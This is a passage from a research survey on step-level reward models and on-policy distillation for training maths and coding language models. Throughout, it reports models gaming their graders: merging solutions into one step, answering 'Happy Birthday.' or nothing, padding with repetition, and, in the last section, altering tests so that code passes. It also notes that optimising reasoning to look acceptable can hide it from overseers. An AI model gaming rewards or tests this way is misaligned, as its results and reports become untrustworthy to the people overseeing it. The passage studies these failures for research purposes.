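$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

where r_t is the score of step t, n is the number of steps, and w is the position of the worst one. A good plan can no longer compensate for a bad calculation. Average accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a right-or-wrong reward, and the model learned in about 30% as many steps.

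They also found that the choice of baseline can encourage gaming. When they subtracted the average score per step of the other attempts, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left the grader with no separate steps to judge.

Even with worst-step credit, gaming returned after about 270 training steps. The model began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The grader scores each step of an answer without using the text after it, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Adding a right-or-wrong reward on a tenth of the problems stopped this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. But nearly all of the lead over using the right-or-wrong reward alone came from one test, the 2023 AMC, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60%.

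Cheng and colleagues hoped that graders that write out their reasoning would be harder to game. Rahman and colleagues tried such graders and found that models still gamed them, using tricks such as appending extra solutions after the answer and compressing whole solutions into a single step. They then gave zero reward to any output that did not contain exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With this rule, training on the overall verdict of their best grader raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on the correct answers. A learned grader can therefore do better than an answer check, at least on ordinary competition problems. However, this grader was trained on the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter student.

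### Teachers after a wrong beginning

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's grade for a token depends on all the text the student wrote before it. If that text contains a mistake, the teacher divides its probability between continuations that stay consistent with the text by repeating the mistake and continuations that stop to fix it. In an example from *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher gave "But" a probability of 74.4% after a faulty passage, while the student's most likely next word was "So", at 50.6%.

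*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why token grades are a poor way to teach a correction, even when the teacher favours it. Under reverse KL, an update adds little probability to a word that the student almost never writes. The attempt also stays unchanged, so if the student wrote "So" where the teacher favoured "But", the teacher still grades the rest of the faulty argument and may favour "But" again at the next position. It never grades the words that should follow "But", because the student didn't write them. The student may learn to interrupt itself, but it gets no direct guidance on how to complete the correction.

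*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how much a wrong beginning lowers a teacher's accuracy. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student attempted 900 mathematics problems, and the researchers selected 150 correct and 150 incorrect attempts. They cut each attempt off at several points and had a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish it 16 times from each point.

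When the teacher continued from partway through the student's correct attempts, its accuracy stayed at or above 93%. On incorrect attempts at problems the teacher could usually solve by itself, its accuracy fell from 82% at the start to 29% about seven-eighths of the way through. By then, half of the teacher's failed continuations ended with the student's wrong answer. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher would succeed less than 20% of the time.

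Other measurements also show a decline, but its size varies:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, found that Qwen3-4B solved 61.0% of competition problems by itself, 28.9% after half of a student's attempt, and 22.4% after 90% of it. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher fell only from 46.6% to 36.5%.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, found that a teacher's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 51.8% after just 300 of the student's tokens. The student's own accuracy was 51.0%.
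- *SCOPE* (2026) found that teachers recovered more often from flawed beginnings to which they assigned a higher probability. Even in the best group, they recovered only about 35% of the time after 80% of the attempt.

The first two measurements don't separate correct beginnings from incorrect ones, so the length of the text could cause some of the decline. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* reports high accuracy on correct attempts, which makes errors a more likely cause than length.

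A teacher that can't finish an attempt correctly may still give some useful grades. In the same study, the researchers asked the teacher to point out errors instead of continuing the attempt. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, and the share was almost the same for beginnings it usually recovered from and those it rarely recovered from. This suggests that the teacher can recognise mistakes it would otherwise repeat, though it doesn't show how many errors the teacher missed.

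### When the loss improves and the model gets worse

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested distillation on problems where wrong beginnings should be common in *Correcting or Continuing?* (October 2026). They selected 904 training problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and used Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The training loss fell steadily, so the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME also fell. Across two sets of experiments, all eight configurations they counted ended with lower accuracy than the untrained student.

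The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 percentage points, and the untrained student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% in repeated tests. Yang and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.0078 from the eight declines, but this treats the configurations as independent. Several of them used the same student and the same 30 test questions, so one baseline score that was high by chance could have made all of those look worse.

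In another experiment, the same training software raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school word problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, which rules out a general software fault. That experiment used a different model and much easier problems, and it doesn't show which difference mattered. Agrawal and colleagues obtained gains from hard problems, but their teacher saw reference solutions and they used a different loss.

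A student can also game a teacher much as it would a reward model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. Before training began, the teacher already gave its best average grades to long, repetitive answers. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

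A likely reason is that the average grade at any position is at most zero, and it reaches zero where the two models agree completely. After a phrase has appeared several times in a row, both models assign a high probability to another repetition. Repetition therefore scores close to the maximum, while the models disagree more on a real attempt at a solution. Excluding from training the answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Having the student imitate good solutions first also reduced the collapse, because the student then wrote fewer repetitive answers for the teacher to reward.

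### Stopping early or rewriting

If a teacher's grades become less reliable as an attempt goes on, the simplest remedy is to grade only the beginning. Zhou and colleagues trained students on only the first 100 tokens of each attempt. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a newer teacher, grading full attempts reduced accuracy from 73.8% to 5.4%, while grading the first 100 tokens raised it to 75.2%. The student and teacher divide text into tokens differently, which may have contributed to the drop with full grading. With Qwen3-1.7B, full grading lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 65.9%, while grading the first 100 tokens prevented that loss but produced no measurable gain.

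In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the student finish each attempt but grade only the first 20%. The student's agreement with the teacher also improved in the later, ungraded part. Their full method beat ordinary distillation by up to 5.3 points, but it also changed the loss, so grading only the early part may not explain the whole gain.

Stopping attempts early changes the training objective unless the trainer compensates for the missing tokens. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* describes a method that stops each attempt at a random point and gives later tokens more weight because fewer attempts reach them. The method closely matched the accuracy of training on full attempts while generating 25% to 48% fewer tokens. But late grades count as much as before, so the method saves computation without making those grades more reliable.

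Other remedies change the text that the teacher grades. Xu and colleagues let the teacher briefly take over the writing when the teacher's most likely next word signals a change of direction, such as "But" or "Wait", and none of the student's five most likely words does. In a trial on 128 problems without any training, replacing only that one word each time raised the student's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.0%. Longer takeovers gave 42.0% at the earliest points, 34.0% at later points and 29.5% at still later ones. By the time of a late correction, the student has written more faulty text, which also influences the teacher.

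Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the whole attempt before grading it. When Qwen3-8B served as its own teacher and saw the reference solution in that role, the trained model solved 9 of 23 questions that it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. The best method that graded the original attempts solved just over half as many, although the sample is small.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision* uses the teacher's ability to recognise errors. The teacher lists the mistakes in a failed attempt, and the student keeps its text up to the last mistake and rewrites the rest using the list and the correct answer. The teacher then grades the new part with the same information. When the teacher took over three-quarters of the way through the rewritten part, it finished correctly 67% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. Some of this improvement must come from seeing the correct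 answer, so a fairer measure is the student's own success rate without the list, which rose from 3% to 16%.

After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 54.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. It scored 2.1 points higher than a student trained on shortened attempts and 1.0 point higher than one trained with brief takeovers. Removing the explanation of the errors lowered the average by 5.9 points, to below ordinary distillation, while removing the answer lowered it by only 0.9.

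### Retraining the teacher or trusting the outcome

Zhang and colleagues train the teacher to handle the student's attempts instead of changing them. They collect the beginnings of these attempts, have the teacher finish them, and reward it for correct final answers. After this training, a Qwen3-4B teacher that took over partway through a student's attempt succeeded 49.9% of the time, up from 28.9%. Its accuracy when working alone fell by 6.6 points, but its student improved from 31.5% to 35.3%. The reward is useful only if the teacher sometimes recovers from a bad beginning, so it can't help on problems the teacher never solves.

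A trainer can also use the correctness of an attempt to decide which grades to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that even a self-teacher with privileged information about the solution completed incorrect attempts less accurately as they grew longer, while its accuracy on correct attempts stayed stable or improved. They therefore use all the grades on correct attempts but only the early ones on incorrect attempts. The cutoff is the point where the teacher becomes more uncertain, on average, about incorrect attempts than correct ones.

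They also change the loss, using forward KL for correct attempts and reverse KL for incorrect ones. Forward KL limits how strongly the teacher can discourage a token, so the student keeps more of what worked. Reverse KL can discourage tokens much more strongly. The combination improved on ordinary self-distillation with three sizes of Qwen3. On an unsolved task, however, every attempt is incorrect, so the student would learn only from grades on its opening passages.

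### What a self-teacher's grades measure

A self-teacher is the same model with feedback in its prompt, and *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what its grades add up to. If the model's probabilities with and without the feedback are consistent with each other, the grades in an attempt y at question x sum to

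$$\sum_t r_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)}$$

where f is the feedback. The total measures how much more predictable the attempt makes the feedback. This is not necessarily the same as how good the attempt is. If the feedback is the correct answer, sound reasoning makes it more predictable, but if it is an error message, a program containing that error does too. Real models also need not be consistent in the required way, so the formula is an interpretation of the grades and not a guarantee.

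Text can also be associated with the feedback without helping to solve the problem. On one coding problem, the self-teacher rewarded "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" about as much as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues test for this by replacing the question with another one while keeping the attempt and feedback the same. If the teacher still gives a token a high probability, the token probably has little to do with the original question. Their method, CREDIT, changes the grade to

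$$R_t = r_t - \lambda \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}, f)$$

where x′ is the other question, π_T is the teacher and λ is 0.1. Suppose the student gives both "import" and "swap" a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives both 0.6. Their ordinary grades are both +0.69. If the teacher's probability with the other question is 0.6 for "import" and 0.01 for "swap", the new grades are +0.74 and +1.15. The word that depends on the question now gets more credit. CREDIT had the best overall results on coding, science and tool use, but it improved only slightly on SDPO where SDPO was already strong.

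A teacher that has seen the solution can also reward steps that make sense only to someone who knows it. This is a separate problem from the loss of expressed doubt, although both can cause early gains followed by a decline. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, reduce the teacher's influence wherever it disagrees strongly with the student. The student's target becomes

$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_T^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_S^{\,\alpha}$$

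where π_S is the student's distribution and α grows with the disagreement. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and α is 0.5, the target is 0.5 for each. DemoPSD outperformed SDPO and GRPO on science questions, and its accuracy on an unfamiliar science test held up while SDPO's gradually declined. But strong disagreement can also mean that the teacher has found a real mistake, in which case this method weakens the correction. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* avoids that difficulty by using correctness, which a program can check, instead of disagreement.

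### Gaming a program, and the safety of step rewards

A program that compares a final number with the correct one stays just as accurate when the student's writing changes, but it checks only what its author thought to check. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a case in which coding models altered the tests so that their programs would pass. The share of tests passed is an exact measurement, but it can rank failed programs in the wrong order.

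Cheng and colleagues were training a model with both step scores and a correctness reward when, at training step 361, the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive answers. Accuracy collapsed four training steps later. They tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed. The step grader also missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

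One safety argument for step supervision is that it can discourage this kind of cheating. An outcome reward reinforces any method that passes the check, including changing the tests. If the reward depends instead on a grader's approval of each step, changing the tests goes unrewarded as long as the grader recognises it as cheating. The argument is weaker for the many step-supervision methods that also keep the outcome reward. It does not apply to step rewards that measure progress towards passing the check, because changing the tests would count as progress. However, training a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable may make that reasoning less informative to the people overseeing the model.
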